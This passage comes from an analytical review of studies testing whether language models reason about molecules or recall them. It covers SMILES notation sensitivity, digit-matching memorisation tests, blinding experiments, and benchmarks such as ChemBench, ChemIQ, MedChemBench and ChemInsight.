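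Kenneth and colleagues found that rewriting a string in a valid but unfamiliar order disrupted the features more than introducing an error that made the string invalid. They attribute this to the position features, but the size of the change probably matters too, since reordering can move almost every character while omitting a bracket removes only one.

Some of the features also helped predict how drugs behave in the body. A weighted sum of features did better than MolFormer's own vectors and standard chemical descriptors on 16 of 21 such tasks. The most useful features for predicting whether a compound causes mutations responded to bonds between nitrogens, nitro groups and azides, all of which chemists already associate with mutations.

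This is evidence that training on strings teaches a model something of chemical interest. But a nitro group looks much the same in most canonical strings, so a feature could be responding to those characters rather than to the chemistry. A direct test would be to write the same group in several valid ways and see whether the feature stays active.

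## Recall of known molecules and tests on new ones

Remembering facts is part of knowing chemistry, but recall makes reasoning harder to test. Students in many teaching laboratories make aspirin from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. A model trained on hundreds of descriptions of this reaction can name the product even if it cannot predict how the functional groups react.

A model may also have read the questions and answers in public benchmarks, a problem called benchmark contamination. MoleculeNet, a widely used 2018 collection of datasets, includes solubility measurements that John Delaney published in 2004. The reactions that Yan and colleagues used come from public patents.

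Patent-based tests usually give credit only for reproducing the recorded route, which makes memory even more useful. *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* (2025) examines 10,000 synthesis routes from patents and finds that only 4,279 start entirely from compounds in a large catalogue of purchasable chemicals. It warns that scoring models on exact reproduction of such routes may reward patent-specific habits over general principles of synthesis. *When Single Answer Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that chemists can often make a compound in several valid ways, so exact match can reject a route as good as the recorded one.

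### Why a change of spelling doesn't settle the matter

Databases usually store a molecule under one canonical SMILES string, and other websites and datasets copy it. A well-known drug's canonical string may appear thousands of times in training text, while most of its randomised strings may never appear.

If a model predicts a reaction correctly from canonical strings but wrongly from randomised ones, the drop in accuracy fits two explanations. The model may have memorised the reaction in its usual spelling and failed to recognise it in another. Or it may have worked out the first answer properly but misread the randomised strings because it had less training on unusual atom orders.

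Steady accuracy across different notations for the same molecule doesn't rule out recall, because a model that can identify aspirin from any valid string can give the same memorized answer every time.

### Looking for memorized values

One way to detect recall is to check whether a model's answers are too exact to be estimates. In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models, three sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5. They used three public datasets of solubility in water, lipophilicity (a compound's preference for an oily liquid over water) and atomization energy (the energy needed to separate a molecule into single atoms). For solubility, the prompt named Delaney's dataset, gave a SMILES string and asked for the measured value.

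The researchers then compared the digits of each answer with the true value:

```
m1, m2, m3 = share of answers that match to one, two and three digits
retention  = m2 / m1, and then m3 / m2
```

A model that has memorized the value 2.37 will nearly always follow the 2 with 3 and 7, while a model that is only estimating will get each later digit right about one time in ten. If a model gets the first digit right for a quarter of the compounds and guesses the other two, it would match all three digits for 0.25% of the compounds (0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1).

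For comparison, Busch and colleagues included both values the models had almost certainly memorized and antiviral potency measurements from 2025, after the models' training data ended. The table also gives the median correlation between predicted and true values, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

| Dataset | Correlation | Three digits right | m2 / m1 | m3 / m2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
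| Solubility | 0.78 | 0.33% | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.39 | 0.33% | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| Atomization energy | 0.01 | 0.16% | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| Antiviral potency (new) | 0.37 | 0.13% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Atomic weights (memorized) | 1.00 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Boiling points from Wikipedia (memorized) | 0.88 | 42.2% | 81.7% | 83.8% |

Results on the three old datasets are similar to those on the new one. The only raised figure, 17.8% for atomization energy, occurs because the second digits of the true values cluster. So although these datasets have been public for years, the models don't seem to have memorized many of their values. Busch and colleagues suggest that how values are published matters more than how long they have been public. Many web pages print boiling points as plain text, whereas benchmark values mostly circulate in separate data files.

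The test can't detect approximate recall, as the researchers acknowledge. It could also miss an access failure, because the solubility question gave only a SMILES string. A model might know benzene's solubility by the name "benzene" but not retrieve it from `c1ccccc1`.

The antiviral results show that the models can sometimes rank compounds whose values they can't have seen. The correlations ranged from 0.03 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.70 for GPT-4.1 mini, and the models tended to get the order right but the scale wrong. This need not involve much chemistry, because larger molecules often bind their targets more strongly, and a model could get part of the order right just from the length of the strings.

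### Hiding the property, the values and the strings

In their main experiment, Busch and colleagues gave each model 1,000 solved examples and asked it to predict the values for other molecules from the same dataset. They did this at six levels of what they call blinding, with more information hidden at each level.

They disguised the values by reversing the scale and stretching it to run from 0 for the most soluble compound to 100 for the least soluble. They disguised the strings by replacing every atom symbol and punctuation mark with another character. With an invented key, `CC(=O)O` might become `QQ<~Z>Z`. The branches and ring closures stay where they were, so the coded string still describes the molecular graph, but in a notation that no model has seen.

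The table shows the correlations for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall.

| Level | Name of the property | Values | Strings | Solubility | Lipophilicity | Atomization energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | given | original | SMILES | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 2 | given | disguised | SMILES | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 3 | "molecular property" | original | SMILES | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 4 | "molecular property" | disguised | SMILES | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
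| 5 | "sample property" | original | coded | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 6 | "sample property" | disguised | coded | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The test used only 150 molecules and two runs per condition, so small differences mean little. The drop in correlation for lipophilicity is large enough to be real, and it appeared in eight of the nine models. GPT-5's correlation fell by 0.40 between the first level and the last.

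Busch and colleagues write that performance that survives blinding, as it did for solubility, indicates robust reasoning, and that a collapse, as for lipophilicity, indicates contamination or shallow heuristics. Their own baselines are evidence against this interpretation. They fitted a formula that uses only the count of each character in a SMILES string. With 1,000 examples, it reached 0.89 for solubility, 0.40 for lipophilicity and 0.90 for atomization energy. No language model clearly beat it at the most heavily blinded level.

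A model can therefore do well on coded solubility strings by learning which characters go with low solubility, without working out how any atoms are bonded. Chemical knowledge does seem to help with lipophilicity. Given ordinary strings and the property's name, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.72, well above both the character counts and a standard method that averages the values of similar molecules, which reached 0.49 at best. The digit test found no sign that the models had memorized the lipophilicity values. The most likely explanation for the collapse is that Gemini 2.5 Pro had learned something general about what makes a compound oily but could no longer apply it.

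Most of that loss came with the coded strings. Hiding only the property's name lowered the correlation from 0.72 to 0.65, and also coding the strings and removing the chemical vocabulary lowered it to 0.42. Busch and colleagues describe the SMILES string as the only input, but their example prompt for level 1 also lists each molecule's name. If the actual prompts also included names, part of the drop may come from removing them.

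Blinding sometimes improved predictions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation for atomization energy rose from 0.06 at level 1 to 0.44 at level 6, and Busch and colleagues suggest that hiding the property kept the model from using incorrect prior information about it. GPT-5 did much worse on the original energies than on the disguised ones, apparently because the original values are large negative numbers, roughly between −500 and −2,500. A change meant to block recall can therefore affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to recall.

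A model might also recall a compound's solubility and then work out how the researchers had rescaled it. To rule this out, they passed the solubility values through a wave-shaped function, which left the true values only weakly correlated with the new ones (−0.19). GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored between 0.63 and 0.75, compared with 0.49 for averaging similar molecules, so they were clearly learning from the examples in the prompt.

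### What coded strings do to memorized facts

Busch and colleagues also blinded the boiling points, which the models had memorized. In this test the prompt contained 30 solved examples.

| Level | Three digits right | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1: everything given | 61.1% | 0.97 |
| 2: values disguised | 10.2% | 0.60 |
| 3: property's name hidden | 51.4% | 0.85 |
| 4: name hidden, values disguised | 2.1% | 0.40 |
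| 5: strings coded | 0.4% | 0.41 |
| 6: strings coded, values disguised | 0.3% | 0.24 |

Hiding the name did little to prevent recall, presumably because the models could tell from the examples that the numbers were boiling points. Disguising the values prevented recall in some models but not others. At level 2, GPT-5 mini's answers showed no retention from the first digit to the second, while Gemini 2.5 Flash retained 79%, so it must often have recalled the boiling point and converted it to the new scale. Coding the strings reduced recall to about the level of chance.

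A model that answers from memory can look extremely sensitive to notation. Between levels 3 and 5, the correlation for boiling points fell from 0.85 to 0.41, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation for solubility fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. The comparison is rough, since the boiling-point figures are averages over nine models and 30 examples are too few for a model to learn much about an unknown code. But it shows that recall can be one cause of notation sensitivity.

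### ChemBench and the complexity of molecules

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) describes ChemBench, a broader test of chemical knowledge and reasoning whose results are also part of the debate about recall. It has 2,788 questions, 2,544 of them multiple choice. The questions come from university exams, question banks and chemical databases, and some are new. The researchers added a marker string that developers can search for to keep the questions out of training data, but this works only if developers use it.

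Nineteen people with chemistry training answered a subset of 236 questions, and could use tools such as web search for some of them. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best person. The scores are dated, since o1-preview is from 2024. The human baseline was also modest, since 13 of the 16 volunteers who described their background were doctoral students, and the questions covered many specialities.

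Some of the models' lead probably came from memory. On questions from a German certification exam about restricted chemicals, GPT-4 scored 71% and the volunteers 3%. The gap mostly shows that the volunteers hadn't studied the regulations. Mirza and colleagues themselves doubt whether we can learn much from such exams about systems that can absorb vast amounts of text.

The models did far worse when they had to reason about a structure. One task asked how many signals a compound would give in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which depends on how many of its atoms have distinct surroundings. o1-preview got 22% right. But the volunteers saw a drawing of each compound, while the models got only a SMILES string, so errors in reading the string may account for part of the difference.

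Mirza and colleagues then checked whether accuracy depended on the complexity of the molecules. They expected models that reasoned about structure to be less accurate on complex molecules, which take more work. They found no correlation, and suggest that the models may rely instead on how close a molecule is to their training data.

That inference is weak, because simple molecules such as benzene appear in far more text than complicated ones, so a model that relied on recall should also do worse as complexity increases. If a model is mostly guessing, its accuracy will stay flat as complexity increases, whatever method it uses when it isn't guessing. GPT-OSS 120B's lower accuracy on complex molecules in MOLECULARIQ and the models' trouble with rare combinations of features are likewise consistent with either recall or reasoning.

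A better analysis would measure how similar each molecule is to the closest well-known one, then compare accuracy among equally complex molecules that differ in that similarity.

### Twelve routes to unpublished syntheses

The surest way to stop a model from recalling an answer is to ask for one that nobody has published. *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026), which Anthropic published on November 9, 2026, reports such a test. Three professors supplied four target molecules that their groups had made, or were trying to make, in unpublished work. Three of Anthropic's models (Claude Mythos 5.1 and early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2) each planned a complete route to every target, twelve routes in all.

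Such targets are difficult partly because of their stereocentres, atoms whose neighbours can take either of two mirror-image arrangements. A route has to produce the right arrangement at each one.

| Professor | Target | The group's own synthesis | Steps in the models' routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noah Burns, Stanford | GDGT-4, a microbial membrane lipid with a 68-membered ring and 22 stereocentres | completed | 29 to 35 |
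| Timothy Newhouse, Yale | Triconnarin D, a natural product with six stereocentres | completed | 27 to 31 |
| Timothy Newhouse, Yale | a two-ring intermediate with five neighbouring stereocentres | in progress | 10 to 15 |
| Sarah Reisman, Caltech | a four-ring compound with ten stereocentres | nearly completed | 26 to 29 |

Each model had one attempt per target and no access to the internet, the literature or reaction databases. The runs took 26 to 84 minutes. The professors received the unedited routes labelled A, B and C and did not know which model had written each one. They could compare the routes with what their own groups had tried in the laboratory.

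Burns compared the proposed routes to the "initial retros [retrosyntheses] I expect from early-year grad students". Newhouse also placed them at the level of a first-year graduate student, and Reisman thought the model could be a helpful tool for this kind of work. In Burns's and Reisman's tests, parts of several routes matched chemistry that their groups had used or investigated. The professors doubted some steps that the models had already listed as most likely to fail.

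The reviewers also found weaknesses. In Newhouse's and Reisman's tests, the models kept to reactions with plenty of precedent, so those tests don't show whether the models can find a less obvious step that shortens a route. The routes to GDGT-4 were long. One of the twelve routes was for the wrong target, possibly because the model misread the structure. If so, the rest of its plan could still contain sound chemistry.

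Kamber's report is good evidence that models don't just repeat answers they have read. The models couldn't have copied the groups' routes, and planning about 30 steps in a workable order takes more than remembering each reaction. The models still drew heavily on memory, as any chemist would, and published syntheses of similar molecules may have supplied parts of the plans. The test is also a limited measure of skill because Anthropic was testing its own models, and the professors knew that a model had written every route, so their expectations of AI could have influenced their opinions.

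The study provides almost no evidence about how notation affects the models' answers. The models received each structure as an image and could check their work with local software such as RDKit. Nobody gave them the same target as a SMILES string or a name to see whether the plan changed.

New reactions are further evidence against pure recall, because a system can't recall a reaction that wasn't already known. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, Google's Gemini 4 and the company's own system, Maria, devised and validated a new one-pot process in 31 days. But Maria combines specialised models, an automated laboratory and the company's reaction data, so the result doesn't show how much of the chemistry came from the language model.

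### Varying novelty and notation separately

Success on new molecules rules out recall of particular answers but leaves open how general a model's knowledge is, because new molecules usually share features with known ones. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) describes a test in which models see the start of a little-studied protein and predict the next amino acid, the unit from which cells build proteins. The latest Claude models could do this, and Tu concludes that Anthropic had trained them on large numbers of protein sequences. They could also do it for 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no close earlier relative, so training on many examples had taught them patterns that carried over to sequences they had never seen. Models could learn patterns from SMILES strings in the same way.

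To find out how much of a model's notation sensitivity comes from recall, researchers would need four groups of questions: well-known molecules in their usual spelling, the same molecules in a rare spelling, and new molecules in both. A rare spelling makes reading harder in either case, but it can only disrupt memories of molecules that the model has seen. This gives:

```
loss on known molecules = accuracy in usual spelling − accuracy in rare spelling
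loss on new molecules   = the same difference for new molecules
part due to recall      = loss on known molecules − loss on new molecules
```

Suppose that changing the notation lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% on known molecules and from 65% to 57% on new ones. Of the 20 points lost on known molecules, about 8 would come from difficulty reading the new notation and 12 from failed recall. This subtraction works only if the two sets are equally hard to read, so researchers would have to match the molecules for size, rings and functional groups. They could check the match by asking the model to count atoms in both sets.

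The experiments so far cover parts of this design. Runcie and colleagues used molecules that entered PubChem after GPT-5's release, and GPT-5 still read them better in MolJSON than in SMILES, so notation can matter even when recall is unlikely. They didn't aim to compare these molecules with famous ones. Busch and colleagues coded the strings of their old datasets but tested the new antiviral compounds only in ordinary SMILES and without solved examples. Their more than 900 antiviral measurements with at least three digits are enough to test the same compounds across the blinding levels with 60 examples in the prompt.

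## What step-by-step reasoning changes

A chemist who can't picture the structure from a long SMILES string can draw it first. Reasoning models can do something similar by writing out the atoms and rings before they answer. If notation sensitivity comes mostly from errors in reading and writing the notation, it should shrink as models reason for longer.

Nicholas Runcie, Charlotte Deane and Fergus Imrie, who later designed MolJSON, created ChemIQ, a benchmark that helps to test this. The benchmark, described in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, has 816 questions that a program generated, mostly from drug-like molecules. Models have to answer them without tools.

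| Task | What the model has to do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | count the carbons or rings in a molecule | 98 |
| Shortest path | count the bonds between two marked atoms | 108 |
| Atom mapping | match up the atoms in two SMILES strings for one molecule | 184 |
| Naming | write an IUPAC name for a SMILES string | 200 |
| Structure and activity | predict a molecule's score from the scores of seven similar ones | 40 |
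| Reactions | write the product of a textbook reaction | 90 |
| Spectra | write the molecule that fits a set of measurements | 96 |

None of the questions are multiple choice, because a model can often answer those by elimination. In one ChemBench question, for example, o3-mini had to choose the SMILES string for a long chemical name. It ruled out two strings because they contained groups that didn't belong.

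Atom mapping bears most directly on Yan and colleagues' claim that models don't grasp the equivalence of notations. For nicotinamide, a model would have to match atom 7 of the canonical string with atom 4 of the randomised one, and an answer counts as correct only if every atom is paired correctly. Even nine atoms allow 362,880 pairings, so a guess is very unlikely to be right. However, the prompt tells the model that both strings describe the same molecule.

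### Accuracy with and without written steps

Three models that didn't reason before answering got between 3% and 7% of the questions right. At their highest settings, the reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 got between 50% and 57%.

Some of this difference arose because models were prompted to give only the answer. GPT-4o's replies to the counting questions averaged two tokens. Its 4% score for counting carbons therefore reflects answers given without any working, and the model might have done better if it had listed the atoms first.

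Gemini 2.5 Flash allows a fairer comparison because users can switch its reasoning off. It scored 3.4% without reasoning and 35.0% with the largest reasoning budget. GPT-OSS 120B improved similarly on MOLECULARIQ at higher effort settings.

Answer format also affected the scores. DeepSeek-R1 often added words or line breaks to its answers, so the researchers wrote a program to extract the answer from each reply. This raised the model's overall score from 23.5% to 50.2%. On shortest paths in canonical strings, the score for the same replies rose from 0% to 66.7%.

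### Canonical and randomised strings

The table shows o3-mini's accuracy on four types of question at each level of reasoning effort, with the figure for canonical SMILES strings first and the figure for randomised strings second. For atom mapping, the first figure is for pairs of strings that start at random atoms but otherwise follow the canonical rules.

| Task | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
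|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 40.7% → 24.1% | 70.4% → 37.0% | 88.9% → 55.6% |
| Atom mapping | 12.0% → 5.4% | 39.1% → 27.2% | 62.0% → 50.0% |
| Naming | 10% → 8% | 18% → 14% | 29% → 28% |
| Reactions | 35.6% → 33.3% | 51.1% → 48.9% | 55.6% → 64.4% |

More reasoning improved accuracy on both canonical and randomised strings but didn't close the gap between them on shortest paths. o3-mini's accuracy on randomised strings was 59% of its accuracy on canonical strings at low reasoning effort and 63% at high effort.

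One reason is that the canonical strings for this task always begin with a marked atom, so a model can often estimate the distance from the other marked atom's position in the string. This shortcut usually fails in a randomised string. The researchers conclude that the models may rely on such shortcuts instead of working out the whole molecular graph. But the paths were between 3 and 20 bonds long, so guessing would be right about once in 18 tries. o3-mini scored 55.6% without the shortcut, so it could often trace the bonds.

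Two strings that follow the canonical rules often share long runs of characters, and a model can match these without using the molecule's graph. Fully randomised strings share fewer of these runs, yet o3-mini still mapped every atom correctly for half the molecules.

At high effort, o3-mini also used more tokens when the string was randomised, averaging about 15,700 per shortest-path question compared with 10,300 for canonical strings. Notation can therefore affect how much reasoning a model needs even when it doesn't affect the answer.

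Runcie reran ChemIQ when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Blopig's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, GPT-5 scored 70.2% overall and made one mistake in the 108 shortest-path questions. The gap between its results on canonical and randomised strings was therefore at most one question, compared with 18 for o3-mini. In the later MolJSON tests, GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort and got 7.8% of the SMILES path questions wrong. Those tests used different molecules, but the result suggests that reading errors can return when a model reasons less.

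For names, o3-mini's nearly equal averages at high effort are misleading. It named 29 of 100 molecules correctly from canonical strings and 28 from randomised ones, but only 16 molecules were in both groups. This gives:

```
right from both strings       = 16
right from canonical only     = 29 − 16 = 13
right from randomised only    = 28 − 16 = 12
wrong from both strings       = 100 − 16 − 13 − 12 = 59
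```

For 25 of the 100 molecules, o3-mini's success depended on which string it received. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since a model can also give different answers when it gets the same string twice.

The effect was much larger for a simpler set of molecules, each with six different functional groups attached to one benzene ring. At high effort, o3-mini named 83.3% of them from canonical strings but only 30.0% from randomised ones. The set had 30 molecules, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance can't explain a difference this large. So the similar averages for drug-like molecules don't show that o3-mini names molecules equally well from any string.

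When the researchers attached three halogens to a single benzene or pyridine ring, o3-mini at high reasoning effort named every molecule correctly from canonical strings. Its accuracy fell to 40% for naphthalene and 25% for quinoline, which each have two fused rings. Randomising the strings made little further difference to accuracy on these molecules, so much of the difficulty probably lay in the rules for numbering fused rings.

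The reaction questions are harder to interpret because there were only 45 with each kind of string. With randomised strings, o3-mini at high effort got four more right, while DeepSeek-R1 got seven fewer.

### Working out a structure from spectra

In the spectra questions, the model receives a molecular formula and a list of nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) signals from the hydrogen and carbon atoms. It has to work out the molecule from these and write it as a SMILES string, so it has no input molecule to misread. All the spectra were simulated and are cleaner than laboratory data.

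For molecules with up to ten non-hydrogen atoms, the reasoning models scored between 74% and 94% at their best settings, compared with 20% to 30% for the other models. The researchers had chosen these molecules so that an earlier neural network built for this task had solved exactly half of them.

Larger molecules were much harder, even though the models also received two-dimensional spectra showing which atoms are close to each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10 out of 50, including one with 25 non-hydrogen atoms. GPT-5 and o3-mini each solved 3. At high effort, o3-mini gave no answer to nine of the questions, even after the researchers resubmitted them. GPT-5 could trace a path through a SMILES string almost perfectly, but it was no better than o3-mini at assembling a molecule from indirect evidence.

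The researchers think the models approached these questions somewhat as a chemist would. In one example, where the formula was C6H14N2O, o3-mini first considered a carboxylic acid, then rejected it because it didn't fit the formula. It counted only 11 of the 14 hydrogens in the signals and suggested that the other three were attached to nitrogen, where hydrogens often don't show up. It then arrived at the right molecule, `CC(=O)NCCCCN`, which does have three hydrogens on nitrogen.

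### Why two studies disagree about names

Yan and colleagues reported that o3-mini translated between SMILES strings and names with 0.3% accuracy. In ChemIQ, the same model wrote correct names for 10 to 29% of drug-like molecules. Reasoning effort alone can't explain the difference, because the model scored 10% even at the lowest effort setting.

The scoring rule may explain much of it. ChemIQ accepts any name that OPSIN converts to the right structure, whereas earlier benchmarks typically required the exact name in PubChem. For one molecule, o3-mini wrote `5-[N-(4-acetamidophenyl)carbamoyl]-4-methyl-2-(4-ethylphenyl)thiazole`. This describes the right structure, but a standard name would list the groups alphabetically and end in "1,3-thiazole-5-carboxamide", so a letter-for-letter comparison would count o3-mini's name as wrong. In ChemDIRT, such a comparison missed more than a quarter of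 the correct names from ChemDFM-R, and it could miss far more from a general model trained less on database names.

ChemIQ's molecules were also probably easier to name. The researchers left out charged molecules, uncommon ring systems and anything with more than 30 non-hydrogen atoms, and they removed the marks that distinguish mirror-image forms. Yan and colleagues' reactions include compounds like the three-ring ketone in the borohydride example.

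The two results are therefore compatible if o3-mini seldom writes the standard name but sometimes writes another name that identifies the molecule. In that case, 0.3% would understate how often the model can identify a molecule by name. But o3-mini failed to name at least 71% of ChemIQ's drug-like molecules, so trouble writing names would still have lowered its consistency in Yan and colleagues' test.

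### One reasoning trace, line by line

A model's reasoning trace is the series of steps it writes before answering. Runcie, Deane and Imrie use traces as evidence that the models reason about molecules, but they warn that a trace may not describe how the model got its answer.

One of their examples is a click reaction, in which copper helps an azide and an alkyne join to form a five-membered ring called a triazole. An azide is a group with three nitrogens in a row, and an alkyne is a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond. In the question, the azide was attached to a phenyl group (a benzene ring within a larger molecule), and the alkyne was `C#CCCCl`. The table paraphrases the main steps in o3-mini's trace.

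| Step in the trace | Check |
|---|---|
| `[N-]=[N+]=N` is an azide, and the copper suggests a click reaction. | Right. |
| The alkyne is "1-chloro-4-pentyn-3". | Wrong. "Pent" means five carbons, and the molecule has four. |
| The triple bond is between the first two carbons. | Right. |
| The correct name is "3-chlorobut-1-yne". | Still wrong. The chlorine is on carbon 4. |
| The phenyl group will be on nitrogen 1 of the new ring and the alkyne's side chain on carbon 4. | Right for a copper-catalysed reaction. |
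| The reaction creates a CH2CH2Cl group. | Wrong. The alkyne already has this group. |
| The product is 1-phenyl-4-(2-chloroethyl)-1,2,3-triazole. | Right. |
| Its SMILES string is `c1ccccc1[n]2nnc(CCCl)c2`. | Right. |

The researchers cite this trace as a case of a model noticing and correcting its own mistake. But the corrected name belongs to a different molecule, `C#CC(C)Cl`, which would give a product with a branched side chain, so the right answer doesn't follow from that name. The model more likely took the side chain from the SMILES string, where `CCCl` comes right after the triple bond.

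The trace fits two explanations: the model understood the reaction well, or it copied those characters into a memorized pattern for triazoles. A randomised string such as `ClCCC#C` would be a simple further test, because it puts the side chain backwards and before the triple bond.

The trace is also incomplete. OpenAI shows only summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, and the researchers copied these from runs in ChatGPT, not from the runs they scored. A step that seems to be missing may be in the hidden text. The same uncertainty affects an o3-mini trace for a ring-counting question, which first gives a count of "only two unique rings", then describes the string as reusing its ring digits, and ends with the correct answer of six without listing the rings.

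Gemini 2.5 Pro's trace for the 25-atom molecule has a similar gap. The model reached a correct name and then drafted an invalid SMILES string, in which the ring digits 1 and 2 each appeared three times. The final answer was correct, so the model fixed the string, but the trace doesn't show how.

Newer benchmarks grade the steps as well as the answers. *ChemInsight* describes one called SUPERChem, which compares a model's reasoning with solutions written by experts. *ChemArgus* (2026) divides problems into smaller questions to find where the reasoning goes wrong. This kind of grading can show that a step is wrong, but not whether the model relied on it. Researchers could test this by editing a step, for example by replacing one name for the alkyne with another, and letting the model continue. If the product never changed, the name probably didn't affect the answer.

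The gains from higher effort settings are better evidence that reasoning matters. They show that the extra tokens help the models, even if we can't reliably tell from the visible text what those tokens do.

### Building molecules and choosing between them

OpenAI has since tested much newer models on problems from drug research. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced the benchmark MedChemBench on November 20, 2026. Its 99 problems come from 117 papers and patents. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery* that each problem recreates a point in a real project. The model receives the team's goal and some of its results, and has to interpret those results or choose what to do next.

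GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5% on MedChemBench, OpenAI's test of drug-discovery chemistry, at the second-highest reasoning effort setting. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra scored 83.3%. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、創薬化学でAIを試す評価基準「MedChemBench」公表 最新モデルは84.5％* (2026), gives GPT-6 Astra's results for each part of the test.

| Part | What earns marks | Share of marks | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
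| Structures | right atoms, bonds and mirror-image forms | 37.5% | 95.4% |
| Explanations | reasons that the evidence supports | 35.8% | 91.1% |
| Choices | ranking and selecting compounds | 17.5% | 50.4% |
| Values | predictions that match the published results | 8.9% | 47.0% |

In one structure problem, models had to attach two pieces to a central core while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and produced a ring of 15 atoms. GPT-5 had similar trouble with ring sizes when asked to write SMILES strings.

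GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on structures and 58.2% overall. From the share of marks for structures, it is possible to estimate how much of GPT-6 Astra's lead came from building molecules correctly:

```
lead overall          = 83.3 − 58.2 = 25.1 points
lead from structures  ≈ 0.375 × (95.4 − 47.3) = 18.0 points
```

Nearly three-quarters of the lead came from structures. The models differed much less in their choices, with all 11 scoring between 43.6% and 52.8%. GPT-6 Luna was in that range even though it earned only 12.4% of the marks for structures.

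The models' choices seem to depend on something other than representing molecules correctly. If representation errors were holding them back, GPT-6 Astra should have chosen much better than GPT-6 Luna, and it didn't. In one problem, the model had to predict how three related compounds would perform as possible cancer drugs. Compound 23 blocked the target protein at a lower concentration, while compound 24 passed through cell membranes more easily and broke down more slowly. Research teams test many compounds because they can't reliably predict such trade-offs, so half marks don't show that the models are worse at this than people.

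More reasoning raised the average score of every model. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 37.4% with no reasoning to 59.8% with the most. The scores are for whole problems, so they don't show whether the extra reasoning helped more with building molecules or with judging them.

OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have been trained on the papers and patents. It also warns that the marking could penalise a sound design that differs from the published one. The results provide little direct evidence about notation sensitivity, because the test does not compare models' answers to the same problem in different notations.

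### Low scores on unfamiliar reactions

ChemInsight gives a much less favourable picture, but of older models. It has 203 questions worth 262 points, arranged in 50 groups and mostly about organic chemistry. The scope score is the percentage of points that a model earns. The depth score gives extra credit for getting through a series of linked questions that become harder. For each such series:

```
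depth = 2 × points earned × sin³(π × share of the series completed / 2)
```

Suppose a series is worth 6 points. A model that earns 3 of them gets a depth score of 2 × 3 × sin³(π/4), or about 2.1, while a model that earns all 6 gets 12. Doubling the points earned raises the depth score almost sixfold. The final score is the total divided by 524, twice the number of points in the benchmark. Only 23 of the 50 groups count towards depth, so even a perfect model would score below 100%.

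The researchers tested ten models, none of them from the GPT-6 series. The table gives scores for six of the ten on questions that required writing a structure and on questions that linked structure to properties.

| Model | Reasoning | Scope | Depth | Writing structures | Structure and properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 27.8% | 10.7% | 20.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 21.5% | 6.9% | 7.8% | 45.0% |
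| DeepSeek-V3.2 | yes | 18.1% | 4.7% | 9.1% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 30.0% |
| Ring-1T | yes | 15.1% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 31.8% |
| Ling-1T | no | 12.2% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 32.0% |

Human experts, defined as chemistry students at leading universities, had a scope score of 36.3%, so the questions were hard for people as well.

Ring-1T and Ling-1T come from the same team, which makes them useful to compare. Ring-1T, the reasoning model, was better at writing structures and at predicting which of several possible products a reaction favours (27.5% against 12.4%), but no better at linking structure to properties. GPT-5 beat Gemini 3 Pro on properties but did so much worse on structures that it scored lower overall.

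The researchers conclude that reading and writing SMILES strings is the main bottleneck, because differences in SMILES performance account for about 82% of the variation in total scores. Much of that figure results from the point distribution, since questions that involve generating a structure are worth 172 of the 262 points. Those questions would dominate the total even if notation caused no special difficulty.

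Many of these questions also require difficult chemistry. In one, a gold catalyst acts on an alkyne attached to a three-membered ring, and the model must predict that the ring expands to four members before writing the product in SMILES. An error could come from predicting the wrong product or from writing the string incorrectly. Also asking for a description of the product in words would help to distinguish the two.

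Written explanations are also marked strictly. The language model that grades them must give no credit for an answer that includes an idea found in neither the question nor the reference answer, even if the idea is chemically true.

Because of these differences, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro's 27.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 84.5% cannot be taken as a measure of progress. In MedChemBench, models earn more than a third of the marks for assembling structures, sometimes from parts supplied in the question. In ChemInsight, they often have to predict an unfamiliar product before they can write it. Running GPT-6.2 Astra on ChemInsight, with answers in both SMILES and MolJSON, would show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from the chemistry and how much from the notation.

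## What chemistry-specific training changes

Longer reasoning helps a model use what it has already learned, while further training changes what it has learned. Training therefore offers another way to find out why models are sensitive to notation. If it made a model accurate in every notation, even on molecules the model had never seen, the original fault would look like a lack of training. If scores rose only in the notation used for training, the improvement would look more like pattern learning.

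### Training on many spellings of each molecule

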